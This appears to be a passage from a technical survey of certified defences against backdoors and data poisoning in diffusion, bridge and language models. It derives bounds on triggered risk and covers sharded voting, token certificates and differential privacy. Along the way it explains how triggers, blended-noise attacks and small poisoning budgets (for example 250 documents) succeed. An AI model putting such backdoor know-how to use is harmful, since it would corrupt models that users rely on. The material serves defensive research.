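The first term is the initialisation error. It arises because the sampler starts from pure noise, while the noising process leaves a faint trace of the image. The second is the discretisation error from moving in finite steps. Here $L$ bounds how fast the true score changes from point to point, and $b^2$ is the average squared length of a data point. The third is the score error, where $\varepsilon^2$ bounds the average squared difference between the network's score and the true one at each step.

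More computation reduces the first two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires $L^2d/\varepsilon^2$ steps for a total error of $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 images ($d=3{,}072$) with $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 31 million steps, while a standard sampler takes about 1,000. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) surveys later improvements. Li and Yan showed in 2025 that the discretisation error in total variation scales as $d$ divided by the number of steps, which lowers this example's count to about 310,000. Jain and Zhang obtained a similar count for an error in KL divergence in 2026 by alternating deterministic steps with short bursts of noise. Another 2026 sampler accepts or rejects each step at random. Its step count grows only with a power of the logarithm of the accuracy, but nobody has implemented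 it yet.

These results still require an accurate score. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) criticizes earlier sampling guarantees for the same reason, since they all depend on an accuracy fixed in advance. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) explains that theorists still assume accuracy because the known learning rates for scores require structural assumptions that are hard to justify for deep networks.

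The choice of distance also affects what a guarantee implies. Chen and colleagues point out that if all images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, any sampler that adds Gaussian noise at the end has a total variation distance of 1 from the data. They therefore stop early and compare the output with slightly noised data. *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (2026) first proves its guarantee in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small Wasserstein distance does not limit the probability of $U$, because probability mass just outside $U$ needs to move only slightly to enter it. The paper also proves a stronger guarantee in total variation, which does limit that probability but requires the score of the data to change smoothly.

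### Why the score error misses triggered starts

The proof by Chen and colleagues compares two random paths from noise to image, one with the true score and one with the network's. Let $u_t(x)$ be the network's error at the point $x$ and time $t$. If both paths start from the same distribution and we ignore the finite step length, Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing random paths, gives

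$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true paths}\,\|\,\text{network's paths})=\int_0^T\mathbb E\,\|u_t(x_t)\|^2\,dt .$$

The expectation is over the true paths, so $x_t$ is a noised data point. Mistakes on rare inputs barely affect this average, just as they barely affect the training error.

Suppose a trigger has length 20, so the squares of its colour values add up to 400. Almost every triggered start lies more than 10 units from the origin in the trigger's direction, but clean noise falls in that region with probability $8\times10^{-24}$. If the network's score were wrong by a vector of length 1,000 throughout the region, the average squared error at the start would rise by only about $8\times10^{-18}$. The theorem would still guarantee excellent samples from clean noise, but the attacker could send triggered noise anywhere.

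Chen and colleagues chose an averaged error because nobody can expect an accurate score where the density is very low and training samples are missing. This average is hard to check because the training loss differs from the score error by an unknown constant. The constant exists because even a perfect network cannot predict the noise exactly.

A small average error does not guarantee even good clean outputs from a deterministic sampler. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a counterexample in total variation distance, so theorems about such samplers also require the network's derivatives to be accurate.

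The newest results for bridge models have the same limitation. Gentiloni Silveri, Durmus and Conforti (2026), in *Diffusion Flow Matching*, study models that connect an input distribution to an output distribution by random paths with fixed ends. They prove

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true outputs}\,\|\,\text{model's outputs})\le C\left[\varepsilon^2+\Delta\left(1+\sqrt\Delta\right)\left(d^2+S^4\right)d\right],$$

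where $S$ measures how sharply the joint density of inputs and outputs varies. There is no initialisation error, because the model starts from real inputs. The term $\varepsilon^2$ is again an average, this time over paths that start from clean inputs. The discretisation term grows with $d^3$, an improvement on the earlier $d^4$, but for a 128 × 128 colour image $d^3$ is about $10^{14}$. With $C=1$ and $S$ left out, reducing the term to 0.01 takes about $10^{16}$ steps.

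The theorem compares the outputs for all inputs together, so it cannot rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger, for the reason given in the previous section. It also assumes that inputs and outputs have a joint density. This assumption fails when the input is a blurred copy of the output with no added noise, because the output then fully determines the input.

A bound on the largest error would cover rare starts. *Direct Estimation of Schrödinger Bridge Time-Series Drifts* (2026) proves such a bound for a class of bridges, using an estimator without a neural network. The proof assumes that the data occupy a bounded region and that their density stays above a fixed minum there. These assumptions exclude the rare inputs that an attacker would choose. The error shrinks like $(\ln M/M)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $M$ is the number of samples and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the target. For $d=3{,}072$,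 $\beta=2$ and a million samples, this factor is 0.993, so the data have barely reduced the error.

### A bound that holds for any weights

Comparing the triggered start with the clean start of the same model avoids using the score. The comparison relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) used this lemma to prove the certified radius for classifiers given in the previous section. No published work seems to apply it to the starting noise of a diffusion model, so the full derivation follows.

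Let $z$ be the starting noise and $g(z)$ the probability that the sampler produces an output in $U$ from that start. The randomness in $g$ comes from the noise in the later steps, which is independent of $z$. The clean risk $p$ is the average of $g$ over $N(0,I)$, and the triggered risk is its average over $N(r,I)$. The ratio of the two densities is

$$w(z)=\exp\left(r\cdot z-\tfrac12|r|^2\right),$$

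where $|r|$ is the trigger's Euclidean length. This ratio rises in the direction of $r$. An attacker with a fixed clean risk does best by concentrating the harmful outputs where $w$ is largest, which is the half-space

$$H=\left\{z:\ \frac{r\cdot z}{|r|}\ge-\Phi^{-1}(p)\right\}.$$

Clean noise falls in $H$ with probability exactly $p$.

To confirm that no other choice is better, let $\lambda$ be the value of $w$ on the boundary of $H$. Inside $H$, both $\mathbf 1_H-g$ and $w-\lambda$ are at least 0, and outside neither is above 0. Their product is therefore never negative, and averaging it over clean noise gives

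$$\Pr\nolimits_{N(r,I)}[H]-\text{triggered risk}\ \ge\ \lambda\,(p-p)=0 .$$

Under triggered noise, the component of $z$ along $r$ is normal with mean $|r|$ and standard deviation 1, so $H$ has probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+|r|)$. It follows that

$$\boxed{\ \text{triggered risk}\le\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+|r|\right).\ }$$

The proof uses no property of the network, so it covers a malicious trainer, a deterministic sampler and any number of hidden triggers. *UniCR* (2022) likewise states the lemma for functions that may be random or deterministic. The bound holds for every $U$, each with its own $p$. It cannot be improved without further information about the model, because a network that is harmful exactly on $H$ attains it. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) makes the same point about classifiers, for which the Neyman–Pearson certificate is the tightest possible when only the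 probability under the smoothing noise is known.

A backdoor is in effect a statistical test of whether the noise contains a trigger. The clean risk is the test's false-positive rate, and the triggered risk is its power. When the distributions of clean and triggered noise overlap, no network can distinguish them better than the best statistical test.

### From clean samples to triggered risk

The user has to estimate $p$ for the model as delivered. If $N$ independent clean samples contain no harmful output, then with 95% confidence $p$ is at most $1-0.05^{1/N}$, or about $3/N$. With a million such samples, $p\le0.000003$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is at most about $-4.53$. The last column of the table gives the number of harmless clean samples needed to prove a triggered risk of at most 1%.

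| Trigger length | Triggered risk after a million harmless samples | Samples needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 25 trillion |
| 10 | 0.99999998 | $9\times10^{34}$ |

The lemma bounds the triggered risk much more tightly than general inequalities based on total variation or KL divergence. For a trigger of length 1, the total variation distance between the two starting distributions is 0.38 and their KL divergence is 0.5. With the same $p$, the upper bound on the triggered risk is 0.38 from total variation, about 0.06 from KL divergence, and 0.0002 from the lemma.

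The ratio of the bound to the clean risk $p$ grows as $p$ shrinks. At length 1, the bound is 70 times $p$ when $p=0.000003$ and about 800 times $p$ when $p=10^{-12}$. The bound still approaches 0 as $p$ does, which is enough for a useful guarantee.

A convergence theorem could be used to bound $p$ without a test. If the data contain no harmful images and the total variation error is at most 0.01, then $p$ is at most 0.01 and the triggered risk at length 1 is at most 0.09. Direct sampling gives a far smaller bound in this case and requires no assumption about the score.

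The bound's main weakness is that real triggers are long. On the pixel scale from −1 to 1 that Chou and colleagues use, a trigger of length 5 can change only 25 colour values by 1 each, which is about eight pixels. The eyeglasses in their face experiment are much larger. Even if they covered only 1% of a 256 × 256 image and changed each colour value there by 1, their length would be about 44, and the bound would be indistinguishable from 1.

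The formula still explains why such attacks work so well. At length 44, a backdoor can fire on nearly every triggered start while its clean risk is too small for any test to detect.

### Honest noise, a bounded shift and a test for harm

The bound holds only if the attacker chooses the trigger without seeing the noise it is added to. Suppose a model produces harm whenever its starting noise is unusually long. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise averages about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. An attacker who sees the noise can lengthen it by adding a vector that points in the same direction. If the clean risk is 0.000003 and the added vector has length 3, the model produces harm about 40% of the time, whereas the bound for a trigger chosen in advance is 6%.

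For a deterministic sampler, the formula also gives a lower limit on such an attacker's success. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality: among all sets of a given probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when extended by a fixed distance.

The bound also requires that the trigger shift the noise without rescaling it. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes BadDiffusion and the related attack TrojDiff as shifts of the noise distribution, but in *DisDet* (2024) the attacker blends the trigger with the noise in fixed proportions. If the noise has weight 0.9 and the trigger image is blank, the average squared length falls from 3,072 to about 2,490. Ordinary noise is that short with probability below $2\times10^{-14}$. A network that misbehaves whenever the starting noise is that short would misbehave on about half the blended starts,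 yet a million clean samples would almost certainly not reveal the problem. The bound for a pure shift does not apply to this attack, and the corresponding calculation for a change of scale gives almost no protection in so many dimensions.

Finally, the user needs a reliable test for membership in $U$. Random errors have little effect. If the test misses 20% of harmful outputs, dividing the estimate of $p$ by 0.8 to correct for this raises the limit at length 1 from 0.00021 to 0.00025. Systematic errors are worse, because an attacker can choose a target that the test never detects, and the user would then count no harmful outputs however often they occurred. The user must also fix $U$ before inspecting the samples, since anyone can define a set afterwards that contains none of them.

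Users who generate images from scratch have a simpler defence, because they can draw the starting noise themselves and no trigger then reaches the model. If the start comes from someone else, they can mix it with fresh noise $z'$:

$$a\,(z+r)+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;z' .$$

A clean start still has exactly the distribution $N(0,I)$, so sample quality does not suffer, but the trigger's length falls from $|r|$ to $a|r|$. With $a=0.1$, a trigger of length 27.7 shrinks to 2.8, and the bound after a million harmless samples falls from practically 1 to 0.04. The mixing also erases most of the information in the start, which is harmless for random noise but not for an image that the user wants to restore.

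### Prompts and images have no random start

In a text-to-image model, the probability of harm depends on the prompt as well as the noise. A trigger word leaves the noise unchanged but replaces $g$ with a different function, which may equal 1 everywhere. The bound still holds for each prompt separately, but to apply it to a prompt containing the trigger, the user would have to measure the clean risk on that same prompt. Testing a million ordinary prompts does not help if none contains the trigger word.

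The bound also fails for bridge models, including the type that *Structured Diffusion Bridges* (2026) describes, because they start from the input image, and the clean and triggered images are starting points with no overlap. Noise in later steps does not restore the bound, because the network receives the exact input in its first step and can respond to a patch by moving the sample any distance. The remaining noise is then too small to hide the difference. Qin and colleagues note that existing defences for diffusion models also rely on a Gaussian start, so they may not stop their attack on bridges.

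The user can restore the bound by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image before it enters the network. The two starts are then $N(x,\sigma^2I)$ and $N(x+r,\sigma^2I)$, where $r$ is now the change that the trigger makes to the image. Dividing everything by $\sigma$ gives

$$\text{triggered risk on }x\ \le\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_x)+\frac{|r|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $p_x$ is the risk on the clean image with the added noise. This is the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, with "the output is harmful" in place of a class label. Classifiers usually need a lower limit on the probability of the right answer. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the lemma in both directions, and a limit on risk requires the upper one.

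Estimating $p_x$ separately for each image is slow. At one second per sample, a million samples take almost 12 days. But $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+a)$ is a concave function of $p$ for every $a\ge0$, so the average of the bounds over many images is at most the bound at the average risk. A user can therefore draw a fresh clean image for each of the million samples, estimate the average risk from them, and insert that estimate into the formula. The guarantee then holds for every trigger up to the stated length, but it bounds only the average over images, so the backdoor could still succeed reliably on a few of them.

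The noise has to be very strong. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 values, so changing each by 1 gives a trigger of length $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$. With $p=0.000003$, the bound falls below one half only if $27.7/\sigma$ is less than 4.53, so $\sigma$ must exceed about 6. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a $\sigma$ of about 12.6. Pixel values range only from −1 to 1, so a $\sigma$ of 6 is three times the full range. The user would have to average blocks of 36 pixels to reduce it to 1, which leaves about 21 × 21 usable blocks of a 128 × 128 image. The 32 × 32 patches in the MixBridge experiments have 3,072 colour values. Changing each by 1 gives a length of about 55, so $\sigma$ must be about 12 even to lower the bound to one half.

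Smoothing is more practical against much smaller changes, but it still needs visible noise. Changing one pixel by 1 in all three colours is a change of length 1.7, as is changing every colour value of a 128 × 128 image by one of its 255 brightness steps. With $\sigma=1$, the triggered risk is at most 0.0026 in both cases, but the noise is as strong as the brightest signal in the image. A bridge model cannot sharpen faces in such a noisy input, so a useful guarantee against patch triggers requires a source of randomness other than noise on the image.

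## Voting among models trained on separate data

Adding noise to the input masks the trigger after a model has learned the backdoor. A defender can also act earlier, during training, by splitting the data into separate parts and training one model on each. A few poisoned examples can then corrupt only a few models, and the remaining models can outvote the corrupted ones.

### Counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a certificate for classifiers. The method splits the training data into $k$ disjoint shards, trains one model on each and returns the answer with the most votes. A hash function, a fixed rule, computes each example's shard number from the example itself. For images, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $k$. If shards were assigned by position in the file, inserting a single example at the top could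 move all the others into different shards and so change every model. Training must also be deterministic, with fixed random seeds and sorted examples, so that a model changes only if its shard does.

Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the vote counts of the winner and the runner-up on some input. Inserting or deleting one example changes one shard and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. The winner is therefore safe against $m$ changes if

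$$V_1-V_2\ge 2m+1 .$$

With 70 votes against 20, the gap is 50 and the largest possible $m$ is 24, because a 25th change could produce a tie at 45. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in another shard, so $m=24$ covers only 12 altered examples.

The proof applies to any two training sets that differ by at most $m$ insertions and deletions, so the developer's data need not be clean. One set can be the poisoned set that the developer used, and the other the clean set that the developer never saw. If the vote on a triggered input is 70 to 20 and the attacker made at most 24 changes, the clean ensemble would have given the same answer. A system that abstains whenever the gap is below $2m+1$ therefore returns a harmful answer only where the clean ensemble would too, and this holds for every $U$. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation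 Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the defender still has to assume that the trigger does not mislead models trained on clean data. The attacker may also be able to force abstentions on triggered inputs. The certificate does not cover a malicious trainer, who can corrupt all $k$ models.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions the method can withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

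| Data set | Shards ($k$) | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Even a unanimous vote certifies against no more than about $k/2$ changes. Certifying against more changes therefore requires more shards, which leaves less data for each model. With 1,000 shards, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 images, and the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images.

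This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes $n$ clean examples, a data set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. Voting among models trained on $N/n$ shards can tolerate up to about half that many, so it would be optimal up to a constant factor if the conjecture holds. So would Finite Aggregation, a refinement from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) that uses each example in several models. If a generator needs at least 10,000 training images, a data set of a million images yields 100 shards, and $m$ can be at most 49.

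### Stability and validity of generated text

Unlike a classifier, which chooses among a few labels, a language model chooses among an enormous number of texts, many of them equally harmless. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish two guarantees. A text is stable at budget $m$ if no attack with $m$ changes can alter any of its tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). It is valid if no such attack can induce a harmful output that the defender has named. They certify validity with a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation.

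Suppose 100 models give 60, 30 and 10 votes to three harmless tokens and none to the harmful target. Moving 15 votes from the first token to the second ties them at 45, so about 15 changes are enough to replace the winner. To make the target win, the attacker's best strategy is to take votes from whichever token is leading. Moving 30 votes from the first token to the target leaves the first, the second and the target with 30 each, and a 31st move puts the target ahead.

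In general, let $V_t$ be the target's votes and $V_c$ those of a rival $c$. After $x$ changes the target has at most $V_t+x$ votes, so every rival must fall to $V_t+x-1$ or lower. The attacker can achieve this only if

$$\sum_{c\ne t}\max\bigl(0,\ V_c-(V_t+x-1)\bigr)\le x .$$

The smallest $x$ that satisfies the inequality is the minimum the attack requires, and the certified $m$ is one less. In the example, the left side is 32 for $x=30$ and 30 for $x=31$.

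The two guarantees can differ greatly. If three harmless wordings have 34, 33 and 33 votes, one changed vote can change which wording wins, but making a target with no votes win takes 26 changed votes.

These counts apply to one token and assume that the text before it is fixed. If an attacker changes the second token of an answer, all the models continue from a different text, and the votes counted earlier for the fifth token no longer apply. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a laboratory instruction in which 2.3 g of a chemical becomes 2.2 g. The quantity is several tokens long, so no single-token certificate protects it.

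In their sequential certificate, the models vote on one token at a time, and the winning token is added to the text before the next vote. If $m$ is within the certified budget at every position, the first token can't change, so the second vote starts from the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The budget for a passage is therefore the smallest budget among its tokens.

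For validity, Ghitu and Wicker feed the models the first part of the harmful phrase and compute how much poisoning it would take to make the vote choose the next token. They again take the smallest value over all positions. This is cautious, since an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote and so needs at least the largest of these amounts. But the certificate covers only that exact wording, so a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

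Sequential voting is slow because all the models must finish each token before any can start the next. In the phrase-level version, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, certifying validity takes a fifth as much computation. However, the models may split their votes among different wordings. In tests with five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker found guarantees similar to those for single tokens, and stronger ones later in the answer, where the models tended to converge on stock refusals.

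The multi-turn version assumes the attacker must succeed on several prompts with the same poisoned data, such as when a user follows up with "Are you sure?". For example, five models might vote 3 to 2 on each of three prompts, with models 1, 2 and 3 in the majority on the first prompt, models 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and models 1, 4 and 5 on the third. One corrupted model can overturn any one of these votes, so no prompt has its own certificate. But no model belongs to all three majorities, so at least one answer stays the same. Ghitu and Wicker use integer programming to find the worst case for larger groups.

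### Certified budgets in the experiments

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples from the Toucan data set into 500 shards and used each shard to fine-tune a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to induce a different valid tool call. The maximum possible is 250, so the models must have been nearly unanimous in at least half of the cases. They could still agree on the wrong tool. The ensemble chose the right one in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

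Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Parallel hardware can remove the delay, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the earlier ones. This made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median budget to 163.

For conversation, they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B on 20 shards of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. The certified stable prefix averaged about 8 tokens, but only at $m=1$ and with a run-off vote between the two leading tokens. At $m=9$ it was about one token.

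The validity results at $m=9$ depend on which certificate we use. The table shows the share of prompts on which the attacker provably cannot induce the first token of the harmful answer.

| Model | Each prompt separately | Multi-turn certificate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The right-hand column bounds how many prompts in a batch of 100 one attack can overturn, averaged over batches. The left-hand column applies to an attacker who targets a single prompt, since that attacker can use the whole budget on it. The theorem behind the right-hand column contains an error. As printed, the program maximises the share of prompts that the attacker overturns, but the theorem then treats this number as the share that survives. The error is probably only in the notation, because the reported percentages fall as $m$ rises, as the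 surviving share should.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a backdoor attack in which the phrase "What do you think?" made the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the three cases where the attack worked best on a single model, it succeeded 40% to 49% of the time. Against the ensemble, it succeeded less than 6% of the time in every case. The certificate can't explain this result, because the attack poisoned 10% of the data and so almost certainly reached every shard. Part of the improvement may come from training each model in the ensemble for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model.

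### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. For the paper, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. No model learned to do this with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

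In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. A certificate should therefore state its budget as a number of examples. A certified share of 0.5% corresponds to 249 examples and a share of 0.00016% to 250, even though the first share is thousands of times larger.

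Even these counts are not directly comparable, because Ghitu and Wicker certify only the fine-tuning data, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were in the pretraining data. All 500 tool-calling models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in it could control every vote. Certifying 250 insertions into the pretraining data requires a gap of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, each trained from scratch. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model among 501 models would give each about 519 million. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

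Actual protection could be much stronger than the certificate guarantees, because the certificate assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model. If even these small models needed more than 100 documents each, an attacker would need over 25,000 to corrupt 251 of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of entering a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, and on about 19 million to plant 25,000.

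Fine-tuning attacks also need more examples than the certificates cover. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for Llama models to learn to comply with harmful requests, but the conversation certificates stop at $m=9$. *SilentCall* (2026) tested hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model and found that, in 161 training runs, no attack with fewer than 750 examples reached a 90% success rate. The budget of 249 therefore excludes only attacks that were too small to work reliably in that experiment, even on a single undefended model. However, the certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

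The figure of 250 does not hold for every backdoor either. Anthropic cautions that it may not apply to larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors meant to make agents run an attacker's command. After ordinary further training on clean data, 250 poisoned documents had no measurable effect at any of three model sizes, though the study trained only one model per setting. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of triggered prompts.

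### Why images rarely produce a majority

Voting works only if clean models often return exactly the same output. Two diffusion models trained on different shards almost never produce identical images, even for the same prompt. If 100 clean models produce 100 different images, each image gets one vote, and two corrupted models that return the same harmful image win. The gap rule would then certify nothing, and the system would always abstain. *SMSR* (2026) describes the same problem for text, where differently worded honest answers split the vote and a minority of identical answers wins. No vote-based certificate for image generators seems to exist yet.

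One possible remedy is voting on discrete image tokens. Some generators represent an image as a grid of codes from a finite codebook and produce the codes one at a time, so the sequential certificate applies to them directly. But many codes can be equally plausible at a given position. If 100 models spread their votes evenly over 50 codes, each code gets two votes and three corrupted models can choose the winner. The certified prefixes for text were also only about 8 tokens long at $m=1$, while a 16 × 16 grid has 256 codes. Validity does not help much either, since a slightly different version of a harmful image has different codes. Ordinary diffusion models don't generate codes in sequence, and encoding their finished images would leave the results just as different from one another. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) uses a codebook against poisoning, but to filter small perturbations out of images for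 a classifier, and its evidence is experimental.

Models can reach a majority when they vote on coarse attributes. For example, each model generates an image, a fixed classifier labels its main subject, and the system returns one of the images with the winning label. If the vote is 90 to 10, the label is certified up to $m=39$. This would stop a backdoor that replaces a face with a cat. Voting adds little for an attribute that is always forbidden, such as nudity, because a defender with a reliable detector can block flagged images from a single model.

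However, the certificate covers only the label. A corrupted model can vote with the majority while its output contains something harmful in a detail that the classifier ignores. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) makes text-to-image models insert a logo without any trigger, which appeared in 24% to 45% of images, depending on the model and data set. A vote on the main subject of the image would not detect the logo.

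For bridge models that sharpen images, a median may work better than a vote, since all the models are trained to recover the same picture. If 21 models process the same input with fixed random numbers, the median of their values for each pixel is the 11th in order of size. Changing three models can move it no further than the original 8th or 14th value. If those two values are within 0.05 of each other at every pixel, no attack with $m=3$ can change any pixel of the median image by more than 0.05, whatever the trigger. The bound is useful only if the models agree closely. When several different details are plausible, as when a model fills in a missing part of a face, the models will disagree and the median will be blurred.

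Sharding also gives a weaker bound that needs no agreement at all. For each request, the system picks one of the $k$ models at random and returns its output. At most $m$ models are corrupted, so

$$\text{triggered risk}\le p+\frac mk,$$

where $p$ is the average risk of the $k$ clean models on the same triggered input. This holds for diffusion and bridge models, for every trigger and for every $U$, and only one model has to run per image. With $k=100$ and $m=5$, the attacker succeeds at most 5% of the time if $p=0$. An attacker who can repeat the request 20 times, however, may succeed at least once with a probability of 64%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% for the same $m$ takes 5,000 models, each trained on one five-thousandth of the data.

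## Limiting the influence of each training example

Sharding confines each poisoned example to one model out of many. A defender can instead train a single model on all the data and limit how much any one example can change the result. Differential privacy is the strictest version of this idea. Computer scientists developed it to protect the people whose records are in a data set, but it also limits what a poisoner can achieve.

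### Differential privacy

Let $M(D)$ be the weights that a randomised training procedure produces from the data set $D$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and every set $B$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in B]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in B]+\delta .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter, not the score error of the same name. When $\delta=0$, the guarantee is called "pure" and means that the maximum divergence is at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, one example can make any outcome of training at most 2.7 times as likely.

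The usual way to train a private network is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, it picks every training example independently with a small probability $\gamma$ and computes a separate gradient for each one picked. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, adds the gradients up, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the sum. Shortening the gradients limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

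The definition transfers directly to diffusion and bridge models. For a diffusion model an example is an image, and for a bridge model it is a pair of images. Once training is over, the sampler uses the weights, the input and fresh noise, but never the data. Fix a harmful set $U$, an input and a trigger, and let $g(\theta)$ be the triggered risk of a model with weights $\theta$. The inequality holds for the event $g(\theta)>t$ at every threshold $t$, and averaging it over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives

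$$\mathbb E\,g(M(D))\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\,g(M(D'))+\delta .$$

Anything computed from private weights depends on a training example no more strongly than the weights do. Privacy researchers call this property post-processing.

### The group bound

An attacker who makes $m$ changes moves from the clean data set to the poisoned one through a chain of $m$ steps, each of which changes one example. Let $\rho_0$ be the risk on the triggered input if training had been clean. With pure privacy, each step multiplies the risk by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so

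$$\boxed{\ \text{triggered risk after } m \text{ changes}\le e^{m\varepsilon}\rho_0 .\ }$$

For $\rho_0=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the bound on the triggered risk is about 2.2% after ten changes and vacuous after 14. For $\varepsilon=8$, it is 0.3% after one change and vacuous after two. To guarantee a risk below 1% after 250 changes, the number of documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most 0.037. If neighbouring data sets are defined to differ only by an insertion or deletion, altering an example counts as two changes, as it did for sharding.

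DP-SGD cannot provide pure privacy, because its noise is Gaussian and the maximum divergence between two shifted Gaussians is infinite. With $\delta>0$, each step along the chain also adds $\delta$, and later steps multiply what earlier ones added:

$$\text{triggered risk}\le e^{m\varepsilon}\rho_0+\delta\,\frac{e^{m\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $m=10$, the second term adds 13 percentage points, raising the bound from 2.2% to 15%. This term remains even if a model trained on clean data would never produce a harmful output, so most of the benefit of a low $\rho_0$ is lost when $\delta$ is much larger than $\rho_0$.

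Part of this loss comes from the calculation. A training procedure satisfies a whole range of pairs $(\varepsilon,\delta)$, and the chain uses only one of them. When every step uses the full data set, an exact calculation is possible. Then $m$ inserted examples shift the sum of gradients by at most $mC$, while the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$. Over $T$ steps, telling the poisoned run from the clean one is at most as easy as telling $N(m\mu,1)$ from $N(0,1)$, where $\mu=\sqrt T/\sigma$. The Neyman–Pearson argument, applied to training noise instead of starting noise, gives

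$$\text{triggered risk}\le\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\rho_0)+m\mu\right).$$

A procedure with $\mu=0.268$ satisfies the definition at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The table compares the three bounds for $\rho_0=10^{-6}$.

| Changes ($m$) | $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0$ | $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ | Exact formula, $\mu=0.268$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0013% | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
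| 10 | 2.2% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 14 | vacuous | vacuous | 16% |

The last two columns describe the same training run.

### An average over training runs

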